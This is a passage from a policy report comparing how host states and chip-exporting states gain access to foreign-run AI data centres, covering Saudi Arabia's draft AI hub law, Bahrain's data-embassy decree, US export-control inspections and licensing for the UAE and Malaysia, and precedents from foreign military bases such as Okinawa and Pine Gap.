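The private hub is the closest to Estonia's room in Luxembourg, but it could have stronger protection. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes the draft as offering "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack", whereas Estonia's technicians have no immunity. However, the treaty would set the limits of these privileges, and Saudi officials could still enter in an emergency. Singh's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* lists cybersecurity threats, fires and floods as emergencies. If the final text does the same, a cybersecurity threat will be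 grounds for the host to enter, which Estonia's agreement leaves open.

A foreign AI campus would fit best into an extended hub, because a company can run one and sell services from it. The guest country would have to guarantee to Saudi Arabia that the company complies with the relevant laws and follows international best practice on data protection and cybersecurity. Bahrain's decree does not make any government answerable for a private operator in this way.

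It is less certain that the company could keep Saudi inspectors out. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), the provisions on private hubs also apply to extended hubs unless the parties agree otherwise. CMS finds the wording on privileges unclear, and Singh describes the protection as limited. The treaty would probably have to settle whether inspectors could enter.

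Foreign law in an extended hub could also benefit the state that supplied the chips. EnterpriseAM cites a Bloomberg report that the Saudi law could let the United States control computing power in data embassies and so keep China from obtaining advanced military AI.

A virtual hub works much like a designated data centre in Bahrain. It needs no treaty, and the courts and authorities of the customer's country have exclusive jurisdiction over the content. The Saudi authorities would keep the power to "take action" if they reasonably consider that hosting or processing the content could be a harmful act against Saudi Arabia or another state, or interference in another state's internal affairs. Bahrain's decree does not mention such a power. The Saudi authorities would not have to prove harm first, but they would need some grounds for suspicion. The content is under foreign jurisdiction, so those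 grounds might come from the provider's records, since Singh expects providers to keep detailed records and be ready for audits.

#### How Saudi Arabia could end a hub

The Council of Ministers, or a body acting for it, could end any agreement or cancel any approval to protect the country's safety, national security and sovereignty, or if Saudi Arabia no longer had diplomatic relations with the guest country. A supervisory authority, which the draft does not name, would oversee compliance and could recommend that the council end or change an arrangement. Singh adds that the government could ban a provider whose operations threatened public order. None of the law firms' summaries mentions a power to suspend a hub while officials investigate a complaint, though the power to "take action" in a virtual hub may cover this.

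A final clause provides that nothing in the law may prejudice Saudi Arabia's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. A company in a virtual hub would have no treaty to rely on, so it would find this clause hard to contest. A guest country would be in a better position because, under international law, a state cannot use its own statute to justify breaking a treaty. If the treaty did not contain the same grounds for ending the hub, Saudi Arabia could close it lawfully under Saudi law and still breach the treaty.

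The draft does not seem to have become law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as not enacted, and the World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May 2026. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), a July summary of the country's new AI and data policies, does not list it. Bahrain's finance minister said at the Davos meeting in January 2026 that his country was still the only one with a data-embassy law, according to Arab News' *Bahrain still the only country with a ‘Data Embassy’ law* (2026). If Saudi Arabia enacts the draft, it will take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette, according to Reed Smith.

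### The World Economic Forum's framework

Other countries also want to be hosts. At Davos in January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, argued that a country without enough water or energy could put its data centre in a country that has them, because power grids cannot be moved. Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Alexandre Fasel, a Swiss state secretary, promoted Switzerland's neutrality and stability on the same panel. He wanted a common framework, like a Vienna Convention for digital embassies, so that governments would not have to negotiate each agreement from scratch.

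Neither man presented a draft law. In Malaysia, a data-embassy exemption could easily conflict with the disclosure law now being prepared unless the two laws made clear which one prevailed.

The World Economic Forum published its framework with the consultancy Bain & Company in May 2026. The framework is a non-binding starting point for negotiations. It recommends that agreements strictly define any request by the host or a third party for access or disclosure, and that each request be logged. It also calls for an independent body, possibly a joint commission, to regularly review audit results, major changes and telemetry (the measurements that machines send about their own operation). Finally, it would let the guest use end-to-end encryption without intermediary keys, so neither the host nor the company running the data centre could decrypt the data.

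These recommendations mainly protect the guest. They treat the host's access as a risk to control but give the host no matching right to check what the guest is computing. Another passage suggests protecting the guest's access to the machines when demand in the host country surges, but it does not address a guest that uses more than its share of power or water. The Forum describes the framework as mutually beneficial, and clear rules may well help a host attract investment. The joint commission could also help the host, because telemetry can show how hard the machines are working. But the framework does not specify who would sit on the commission or what it could do if it found a problem.

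### Treaty or statute

The World Economic Forum considers a statute quicker than a treaty. In Bahrain, that has been true only since the law came into regular use. The decree dates from 2018, but the announcements about Italy, Cyprus and Bermuda came in 2025 and 2026. Bahrain then admitted Cyprus and Bermuda within a week of each other. Luxembourg, by contrast, negotiated separately with Estonia and Monaco, signed the two agreements four years apart and put each before its parliament.

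Exemptions granted by treaty are more durable than those granted by the host's own law. Luxembourg must give Estonia 24 months' notice and cannot shorten that period alone, while Bahrain could remove Italy from its list with 120 days' protection, or amend the decree to allow even less. That is enough time for a company that rents computing time to move its data out of Bahrain. A company that had built its own campus could copy out the weights but could not build another campus elsewhere in 120 days, so it would probably ask for a treaty or a long contract with the host government. The host has good reason to resist, because a short notice period is one of the few strong protections it has when it cannot read what is on the machines.

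The remedies also differ. If Luxembourg broke its agreement, Estonia could take it to arbitration. Bahrain's decree provides no tribunal, so a foreign state or company that lost its exemption would have to rely on the Bahraini courts or on some other treaty. Cyprus may get little help from its memorandum of understanding, since governments generally use such documents when they do not want to be legally bound. For local creditors, though, the decree is better than the treaty, because it does not stop a Bahraini court from seizing the operator's machines.

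A host that chooses Bahrain's approach keeps the right to enter the building, count the accelerators and measure the electricity. It gives up authority over the content, which would show what the accelerators are doing. This suits a cloud centre that stores foreign companies' business records better than a site for training AI models. A host drafting such a law for AI sites could leave "computational results" out of the exemption, or require the provider to report how many accelerators each customer uses and for how long.

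## What inspection rights do chip-exporting states demand abroad?

A state that supplies AI chips can make visits by its officials a condition of sale, so a host country may have to admit them to a data centre even if it keeps its own officials out. In practice the supplier state is the United States. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), no rival yet matches Nvidia's best chips for training AI models, and AMD and Qualcomm need the same US approvals for theirs.

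### How a licence becomes a right to visit

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides whether a company may ship controlled chips abroad, and it can attach conditions to the export licences it grants. These may require the buyer to keep records, turn away certain customers and let US officials inspect the chips. Most buyers agree because they cannot get the chips otherwise.

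An inspection may be unlawful even if the buyer has agreed to it in writing. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless some rule permits it. The usual basis is the other state's consent. A company can let foreign officials onto its premises, but it can't authorise them to do official work in the country. Some states enforce this through criminal law. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code punishes anyone who, without permission, performs acts on Swiss soil for a foreign state that are reserved for public authorities. If US officials audited a data centre in Zurich on the operator's invitation alone, the employees who helped them might face prosecution, even if the officials had diplomatic immunity.

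Some host governments sign an understanding that sets out how visits work, and others simply tolerate them. If a host refuses, US officials have no lawful way in, but the United States can restrict what it sells next. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explains that in October 2022 the United States made clear it may tighten controls on a company whose government prevents checks. Under a BIS policy memorandum of the same month, after 60 days without a check, BIS starts to put the company on its Unverified List, which closes the simpler routes for US exports. After 60 more days, it starts to move the company to the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. Because these restrictions fall on the company, it has a strong reason to lobby its government to allow the visit.

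### What happens in an end-use check

An end-use check is a visit to confirm where exported goods are and how the buyer uses them. It can take place before BIS grants a licence or after delivery. A pre-licence check is meant to confirm that the buyer is genuine and has a building that could hold the equipment.

BIS first chooses a shipment, often because something about the buyer or the route looks odd. A US official, often an export control officer whom BIS stations abroad for such checks, then arranges a date with the buyer and, where the host country requires it, with a ministry. At the site, the official asks to see the goods listed on the licence. In a data centre, the official finds the racks, compares the serial numbers on the servers with the shipping papers, and asks staff who is using the machines and for what purpose. If any servers are gone, the operator has to show where they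 went. The official reports to BIS, which can close the file, ask for more documents, list the buyer as unverified or open an investigation.

A visit can confirm that the chips are still in their racks, but a new customer in another country can start renting them the next day. Under its later programmes, the US therefore also asked for customer records.

### The 2004 understanding with China

The clearest precedent for negotiated consent comes from the United States and China. Around 2000, most US end-use checks in China concerned high-performance computers, which raised much the same worries as accelerators do now. FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks* reports that US officials complained for years that China did not cooperate.

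In April 2004 the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce exchanged letters agreeing on procedures for end-use visits and a way to consult when problems arose. BIS (2006) calls this agreement the End-Use Visit Understanding. FreightWaves' *U.S. wants more assurance of export compliance from China* reports that Kenneth Juster, then the Commerce official in charge of export controls, argued that the United States had to be able to make routine checks if it was to license exports on the strength of a buyer's commercial reputation. It also reports that the Commerce Department, when it announced the understanding, said it hoped more high-technology exports to China would follow. By October Juster was reporting that US teams were making the scheduled visits without resistance and had found no diversion.

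China's consent to end-use checks has needed repeated negotiation since the understanding. In 2006 the two ministries were still telling each other that its full implementation was essential to high-technology trade. The same year, a report by US inspectors general, published by the Department of Defense (2006), listed BIS's end-use checks among several concerns about export controls on China. In August 2023 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, was in China with officials who again set out what they expected from end-use checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023).

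The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* explains that, for some US licences, the Chinese importer must obtain an end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce. The ministry therefore learns who is buying controlled American goods before they arrive. Other countries that host AI data centres could issue similar statements and so have a list of large chip purchases on their territory without entering the facilities.

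### The Data Center Validated End User programme

Licensing each shipment separately is slow. Under its long-standing validated end user programme, BIS instead examines a buyer once, and exporters can then ship to that buyer without individual licences. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the programme to data centres in countries where advanced chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule was published in October 2024 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

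An operator that applied had to disclose a great deal:

- its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it
- any dealings with organisations on US blacklists
- the physical and digital security of each location, and which employees could get in
- its network design, service providers and supply chain
- how much computing power each intended use would need

Once approved, a data centre operator had to report twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on the chips it held, when they had arrived, who had received them, what it was using them for, and who its customers were. BIS could add conditions, such as barring access for people working for blacklisted organisations or capping the computing power sold to customers from countries of concern.

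The operator also signed a statement allowing US officials to review the site in person and verify that the operator was meeting the conditions, according to the regulation as reprinted by CustomsMobile, a trade-law website. These reviews covered misuse of the computing power as well as the theft or resale of chips. Officials could therefore examine the building, hardware and records. The only information about the workload in the regular reports was the operator's own description.

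The rule called for assurances from the host government that the technology would be safe and secure. An interested company's national government would have to approach the US Commerce and State Departments to give these assurances. BIS was less definite when it announced the programme, writing that authorisations "may include" such assurances. US agencies would also consider how well the host controlled its own exports.

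The host state got no comparable rights. The operator's reports went to BIS, and the rule's preamble does not mention giving the host a copy or letting its officials join a site review. A host could have asked for both in return for its assurances, since the application was unlikely to succeed without those assurances.

#### What remains of the programme

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule created two new authorisations, the Universal and the National Validated End User (US customs notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, 2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

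That announcement removed nothing from the regulations, which still contained the promise to allow on-site reviews in June 2026. BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule and the Data Center Validated End User programme on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Many of the conditions survived in individual deals. In *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis found that the administration was applying the Diffusion Rule's security and customer-screening requirements country by country and case by case. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip sales to China also requires buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The 2024 programme publicly listed what operators must disclose, but US law generally keeps the terms of individual licences confidential,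 so a host negotiating today can't easily find out what other hosts accepted.

### Inspection by the seller

The rule of November 2026 also relies on a different inspector. An American supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's power. An H100 is rated at roughly 15,800, so about 760 would reach the threshold. The cluster of about 36,000 newer Nvidia chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would be far above it.

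The supplier must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The supplier would then be shipping at its own legal risk, so it has good reason to stop.

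The operator gives its customer information to a private company, which must be able to show it to BIS. No US official has to enter the host country, so nobody has to ask its government for consent. Malaysia does not yet require data centres to disclose their end users to its government, so an American chip seller may know more than the Malaysian trade ministry about who is using a data hall in Johor.

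Data centres that already sold large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that do not "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a partnership that included a one-gigawatt AI data centre, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The chips still needed US export licences, which came slowly.

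In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the export of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors to the Emirati AI company G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain. That was enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years.

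#### What the public knows about the conditions

The US government described the conditions of these approvals only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". This leaves unclear whether US officials may enter the data halls, how often, or who reads the reports.

The Emirati side gives more detail. G42 and the UAE's embassy say that the company's compliance system, which it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, includes audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments. If that is accurate, the UAE has a share in the oversight, which the 2024 programme did not offer hosts. But G42 and the embassy want more chips, and outsiders can't compare their descriptions with the licences. "Oversight by both governments" might mean joint visits with full access to the auditors' findings, or a meeting once a year. It also matters who appoints and pays the third party.

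Morgan Lewis expects such systems to shape what the US government asks of other companies in the region (*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). Other Gulf hosts may therefore copy a standard whose terms they have not seen.

#### The July 2026 rule

In July 2026 the United States largely replaced licences with a list of trusted recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies, eight American companies and their subsidiaries, and G42 and its cloud company Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence.

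The rule does not require G42 to accept audits, send reports or admit US officials. Just Security, a journal of law and national security, objects that the Commerce Department gave up the security conditions it had imposed on earlier shipments, along with the limits on Chinese customers. The United States can still do some checking through BIS's export control officer in the UAE, and the approvals leave in place the separate controls on dangerous uses and users.

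G42 and Core42's approval lasts only until 6 April 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again. The Commerce Secretary would decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. This deadline can have much the same effect as an inspection clause, because G42 would find it awkward to turn away an American official shortly before asking for more chips.

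The rule does not define what it means to become a US company. G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares. It has held exploratory talks about such a sale, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring.

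G42 is an Emirati company operating in the UAE, so the government has authority over both its managers and its buildings. If a sale made G42 an American company, the United States could claim authority over it based on its nationality and order it to produce records, without needing a special inspection right. The UAE would keep its power over the territory, but the operator would be foreign.

The November 2026 rule then restored one of the lost limits by placing the new control on Chinese customers among the end-use rules, which the July approval does not override. G42 may therefore buy chips freely, but it appears to need US permission to provide Chinese companies with computing above the threshold.

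#### Humain

Saudi Arabia did not receive the upgrade that the UAE did. Humain had at least some of its Blackwell chips by December 2025, and its duties depend on licences that are not public. A Saudi hub law would not release Humain from those duties, whichever category of hub its data centres joined, because the licence conditions attach to the chips and the buyer.

The arrangements differ most in what they offer the host.

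| Arrangement | Who may enter | Who sees the results | What the host learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use visits in China, 2004 | US officials, under agreed procedures | BIS | The buyers it certifies, and whatever consultations reveal |
| Data Center Validated End User, 2024–26 | US officials | BIS | No right to the results in the rule's preamble |
| G42's own system, as G42 and the embassy describe it | Auditors and third-party validators | Both governments, to an unknown extent | Possibly the audit findings |
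| Humain's licences | Unpublished | US government, through required reports | Unpublished |

### Malaysia's permit rule

A host country can also set up its own checks on chips. In July 2025, Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for US AI chips leaving the country, including those only passing through. At the same time, the trade ministry reminded companies that the Strategic Trade Act already requires anyone who knows or suspects that a buyer will misuse goods not on Malaysia's control list to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them.

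Malaysian officials enforce the rule under Malaysian law, so no foreign official needs Malaysia's consent. The results go first to the Malaysian government, which can then decide what to share with Washington. The rule also addresses part of the American complaint, since smuggling chips through Malaysia now breaks both countries' laws.

But the permit applies only when chips move. A server that stays in its rack in Johor while a company in Hangzhou rents it needs no permit, and by 2026 the United States wanted to control this kind of rental. In November it added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and, despite its own permit, Malaysia, because it saw an unacceptable risk of diversion in those countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

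US companies are exempt from the new requirement if their supplier sends monthly reports to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A US cloud company can therefore equip a data hall in Johor more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, which increases the share of Malaysian computing that foreign companies operate.

### Protection of technology or loss of sovereignty?

Supporters of these conditions argue that controls on physical shipments achieve little without them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as the United States restricted chip exports to China from the early 2020s. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this rise to Chinese companies renting chips abroad that they could not buy. BIS fears that this computing power will help rival states with weapons, surveillance and military planning. Just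 Security adds that less American oversight in the Gulf makes it harder to protect model weights from theft. On this view, the host country loses nothing it had, because it can refuse the chips and so avoid foreign inspections on its territory.

Refusing is hard, however, when no other supplier has equivalent chips, and harder once a host has paid for the building and the power lines. EnterpriseAM describes Emirati leaders as choosing between control of G42 and access to the best chips. The conditions also serve purposes other than protecting technology. Before the November 2025 approvals, the Commerce Department reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. The July 2026 rule cites the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its investments in the United States. A host that agrees to inspections for security reasons may therefore find that its chip supply depends on other matters,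 such as investment.

The terms can also change after the chips are in place. BIS now says its 2023 rule already covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company that was a data centre's main remote user, although many companies had understood such rentals to be lawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise that its export regulations did not cover the sale of computing capacity, and that BIS had supported a bill to let it regulate such sales, which Congress has not passed. American lawyers' doubts about BIS's authority under US law give a host country good grounds to object when BIS regulates a service provided on its territory.

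Dependence on American chips may also give the host some influence. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington, argues that the Gulf gains autonomy over time by building itself into America's computing network. Just Security, which criticises the July rule, agrees that the rule will increase the UAE's influence over US AI policy. The UAE has this option because it has a trillion dollars to invest and hosts American military bases. Malaysia has less to offer, and the United States tightened the rules for it in the same year.

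The supplier state can learn which companies use the machines while the host does not know. This seems a larger problem than the visits themselves, since the host can consent to those, limit them and send its own officials along. A host could agree to inspections only if it receives a copy of every inspection report and customer list. The supplier state would probably object that a host with a stake in the data centre might warn the operator before a visit or pass customers' secrets to its own companies. The two governments could partly meet that objection by giving the host the report only after the visit, with customers' technical secrets removed.

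## How much access do hosts have to foreign military and intelligence bases?

Foreign military bases raised the question of host access long before data centres did. The home state keeps secret equipment on a base, local people live beside it, and the host must decide what its officials need to see. Unlike an embassy, a base is not automatically closed to the host, so access depends on what the two governments have negotiated. German officials have a general right to enter American bases in their country, Japanese officials may ask to enter, and Cuban officials have no means of gaining entry. At Pine Gap in Australia, the host's own staff help run the site.

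### What a status-of-forces agreement does

A status-of-forces agreement is a treaty about the legal position of one state's troops in another. Under the 1951 agreement among NATO members, if an American soldier stationed in Italy runs over a pedestrian while off duty, the Italian courts have the first right to try him, but if he was driving on duty, the American military has that right. The agreement also lets the force import equipment without paying customs duty and exempts soldiers' military pay from the host's income tax.

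The land under a foreign base remains the host's territory, and the state operating the base is closer to a tenant than an owner. Its troops must respect the host's law. But the 1951 NATO Status of Forces Agreement contains little detail on whether the host's inspectors may enter the base, so some governments have negotiated a second agreement on inspectors' access.

### Germany's right to enter on notice

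Germany's second agreement is the *NATO SOFA Supplementary Agreement* of 1959, with Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. The seven governments revised it in 1993, and the new text took effect in 1998. The bill to approve the revision, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Abkommen vom 18. März 1993* (1993), explains that German unification had changed the legal, political and military situation.

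Article 53 applies German law to a foreign force's use of its base. The main exception is for internal matters that have no foreseeable effect on neighbours or the public, so German law covers a leaking fuel tank but not the barracks timetable. A protocol to the agreement requires the force to admit federal, state and local officials, after they give notice, so that they can carry out their duties. In an emergency, it must admit them immediately, without notice. The commander can send an escort, but the visit does not require the commander's consent. The two sides must also cooperate in fields including fire protection, industrial inspection, drainage, soil contamination and telecommunications.

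The main limit on host access is military security. Classified areas, equipment and documents are inviolable, even in an emergency. A German official could take soil samples beside a fuel depot but could not demand entry to a locked signals room. The access rule does not limit how much of a base the force may classify. If a home state used the same wording for an AI site, it would probably classify every server hall, and inspectors could then see only the generators, transformers and cooling plant.

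When German law requires a permit, the German authorities apply for it on the foreign force's behalf and defend it if a neighbour objects. The force must keep strictly to the permit's terms, but Germany is not allowed to enforce them. An official who found a breach would have to raise it with the force's commanders or start the dispute procedure.

Article 80A sets a deadline for almost every step of that procedure. The two sides first try to settle the matter locally or through their superiors. After 15 days, either can ask for a joint commission, which must meet within ten days and make its recommendations within 60 more. Germany appoints as many members as all the other parties to the dispute together. Where appropriate, the commission first recommends interim measures, such as shutting a leaking pipe while the two sides argue about who pays. The final recommendations take effect unless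 a party objects within 15 days.

A dispute can therefore go through the whole procedure in about 100 days. Under Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg, appointing the arbitrators can itself take three months. But their decision would be final, while any party can reject the German commission's recommendations and send the dispute to diplomats, with no further deadline.

### Japan's right to ask

Japan's status-of-forces agreement with the United States dates from 1960. In September 2015 the two countries added an environmental agreement, which promises Japanese authorities "appropriate access" in two cases: after a recent spill, and for surveys of land that the United States is about to return to Japan.

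The US-Japan Joint Committee's *Cooperation Concerning Environmental Matters* (2015), a memorandum of the same day, sets out how this works. After the United States reports a spill, national or local officials may ask to watch the clean-up. The commander of US forces in Japan, or someone he appoints, gives the request "all due consideration" and decides whether a visit would interrupt operations, weaken security or hinder the running of the base. He must answer as promptly as practicable but has no fixed deadline. Officials may also ask to take samples, but only alongside sampling by the US forces.

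The rule is firmer for land that is about to be returned. Officials are "normally" allowed in if the two governments have set a return date and the visit doesn't disrupt the base. But visits can start no earlier than 150 working days before that date, which leaves about seven months to survey land that the military may have used for decades.

Under the memorandum, if chemicals from outside a base may threaten people on it, the US commander can ask Japan to investigate, and Japan "will" share its results and take appropriate measures. The memorandum gives Japan no matching promise about pollution from the base.

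When the agreement was signed, Kadena Air Base, an American base on Okinawa, published a news item saying it clarified that Japanese officials "will have access" after a spill. An Okinawan newspaper report, *US and Japan sign environmental agreement, but no obligations placed on US* (Toiyama, 2015), emphasised the opposite. The memorandum supports the newspaper's headline, because it requires the commander to consider a request for access but not to grant it.

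### What happened in Okinawa

The first large test came on 10 April 2020, when about 60,000 gallons (227,000 litres) of firefighting foam leaked at Futenma, a US Marine Corps air station in Okinawa. Some of it ran through a storm drain into a stream and a neighbourhood. The foam contained PFOS, which belongs to the PFAS family of long-lasting chemicals suspected of harming human health. According to Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the American military, Okinawa's vice-governor toured the scene a week later, and Japanese officials took water samples four days after that.

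The Marines removed soil from the area on 24 April, and Japanese officials sampled the ground there on 1 May. A spokesman for the prefecture told Stars and Stripes that this was the first time it had been able to take water and soil samples under the 2015 agreement. Officials could check whether the ground below the removed soil was clean, but they could not test the soil that had been there when the foam leaked. In a report to a UN investigator, the Okinawa Prefectural Government (2026) complains that inspections often come after the US military has removed contaminated soil or water.

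The agreement helps much less with pollution that has built up over many years, because there is no fresh spill to trigger it. Okinawa suspected that foam from past fire training had reached its drinking water. In February 2019 it applied to enter Futenma under an older arrangement from 1973. Applications for Kadena Air Base and Camp Hansen followed in May 2020 and December 2021. The US military refused in December 2025, almost seven years after the first application.

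The U.S. military gave two main reasons for refusing Okinawa access to its bases, according to Jiji Press' *U.S. Military Rejects Okinawa Access Requests over PFAS Findings*. It said that no clear data showed the bases were the source of the PFAS, and that the prefecture's sampling plans had shortcomings. Okinawa answered that the first reason was circular, since it wanted access to find the source. The second objection was fairer, because the plans lacked details about where samples would be taken, but the military could have raised this in 2019 and asked for a better plan.

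US Forces Japan also pointed out that civilian activities such as firefighting and sewage treatment release PFAS, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *US Denies Okinawa Prefecture Base Access For ‘Forever Chemicals’ Tests*. These activities may well explain some of the pollution in Japan, but they fit the measurements around Kadena poorly. Japan's limit for these chemicals in water is 50 nanograms per litre. The prefecture found at most 35 in groundwater upstream of the base and up to 1,675 in a river that flows through it. The base is therefore the likely source, though the measurements can't identify the tank or training ground responsible.

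A host's own precautions can count against it. The military gave another reason, citing as evidence of improvement that the town of Kin, near Camp Hansen, had switched from its local water sources to the prefecture's supply. The prefecture replied that Kin might need its old wells again.

The refusal also costs Okinawa money. The prefecture has to keep replacing the carbon filters that remove PFOS from its tap water, and it has asked the Japanese government to help pay. The government declined because a link to the bases is hard to confirm, and the link is hard to confirm partly because the prefecture can't go in to look for proof.

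The dispute continued in 2026. White foam came out of a manhole near Futenma in January, and the military refused a civic group's request for inspections, according to Jiji Press' *Mysterious Foam Causes Concern among Okinawa Citizens* (2026). By April, the prefecture was also planning to request records of the PFAS stored at another base, Kinser (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

### Guantanamo Bay

Cuba has less access than Japan, even under the terms of its agreements. In 1903 it leased the land and water at Guantanamo Bay to the United States for a naval base. The lease recognises Cuba's "ultimate sovereignty" but gives the United States "complete jurisdiction and control" for as long as it occupies the area. Cuba kept a right for ships in the Cuban trade to pass through the bay, but no right to inspect the base. Under a 1934 treaty, the lease continues until both governments agree to change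 it or the United States leaves, so Cuba cannot end it alone.

The lease also forbids private businesses on the base. A McDonald's opened there in 1986. A restaurant for the garrison may or may not break the rule, but Cuba could not send an inspector, and the lease provides no tribunal to hear a complaint. The present Cuban government regards the base as an illegal occupation and has declined to cash the rent cheques for decades, but the United States still controls the land.

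In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that foreign prisoners at Guantanamo could challenge their detention in American courts, because the United States had complete control there in practice. The court rejected the government's argument that they could not because Cuba was sovereign there. A host can thus keep formal sovereignty over a site while only another country's courts can supervise what happens inside.

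### Pine Gap

Pine Gap, near Alice Springs in central Australia, is a ground station for American intelligence satellites. Australia and the United States agreed in 1966 to build it and describe it as a joint facility. Australian officials work there every day, so Australia's access does not depend on visits.

Ball, Robinson and Tanter (2016), in *Australia's participation in the Pine Gap enterprise*, found that Australians at the base have access to all areas except the US cryptographic room, where the Americans handle their own codes. Australians once faced restrictions in the operations room, but by the end of the 1970s they worked in all its sections, and some now direct shifts there.

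Australian governments describe their side of the arrangement as "full knowledge and concurrence". *Securing Australia's Sovereignty* (Marles, 2023), a statement to parliament by the defence minister, defines full knowledge as a detailed understanding of any foreign capability or activity on Australian territory. Concurrence means that Australia approves its presence and purpose, but not necessarily each task. The United States consults Australia about new purposes and significant changes to existing ones.

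#### Do host staff amount to oversight?

As part of his case, Marles told parliament that Australians and Americans share command and that half the personnel are Australian. Declassified Australia's *The Myth of a ‘Joint’ Pine Gap* (2026), by the journalist Peter Cronau, accepts that the headcount is roughly even but argues that the jobs are unequal. The chief of the facility is always an American, and the deputy has been an Australian since 1988.

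According to Ball and colleagues, about 420 Australians were stationed at Pine Gap in June 2008. Some 320 worked for contractors, 50 were police officers guarding the site, and only about 50 worked in operations. Declassified Australia estimates that a total of 180 Australians and Americans do the intelligence work. On those figures, Australians hold a little over a quarter of the intelligence jobs, which are the ones that matter for oversight, although the figure of 50 dates from 2008. Many of the other Australians cook, clean, maintain the buildings or look after the gardens.

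The headcount matters less than Declassified Australia suggests, because a few well-placed people can learn a great deal. Ball and colleagues found an Australian in every team of interest. Cameron Ashe, a former Australian deputy chief of Pine Gap, has said that he was jointly responsible for all aspects of the facility, including making sure that his government had full knowledge and concurrence.

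There is less evidence that Australia can stop anything. Ball and colleagues and Declassified Australia both conclude that most instructions to the satellites come from the United States and reflect its priorities. The United States might, for example, use Pine Gap in a war that Australia opposes. If the two governments had already agreed that the base may support American military operations, Australia would have concurred in the purpose under Marles's definition, so the new task might need no further approval. An Australian on shift could report the task to Canberra, but no public rule lets that person refuse it on the government's behalf.

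Declassified Australia makes a weaker argument from a leaked American document, which states that the United States will not operate Pine Gap for any purpose without Australia's "full knowledge and compliance". Cronau takes this to mean that Australia obeys the United States. The sentence reads more naturally as a condition in Australia's favour, in which "compliance" is a poor choice of word.

Marles gave an interview six days after his statement that shows the policy can leave out important details. In the Australian Department of Defence's transcript, *Greg Jennett, ABC News24, Afternoon Briefing* (2023), Jennett asked how Australia could have full knowledge of visiting American bombers when the United States won't confirm whether they carry nuclear weapons. Marles replied that Australia knows the objectives of what is on its soil and that the policy is "not about the specifics of any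 given task". By that definition, full knowledge may not include whether a bomber carries nuclear weapons. A host with the same policy at an AI site could know that the site trains models for scientific research without knowing which models, or what else they can do.

There is also evidence that the United States has left Australia uninformed. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, it put Pine Gap on nuclear alert without telling the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, according to Declassified Australia. It also passed intelligence from Pine Gap to Israel without Australia's agreement, according to Space4Peace's *A remote spy base and a ‘criminal’ blockade raise questions*. Both happened before Australians worked throughout the operations room, so they are weaker evidence against the current arrangement than against the old one.

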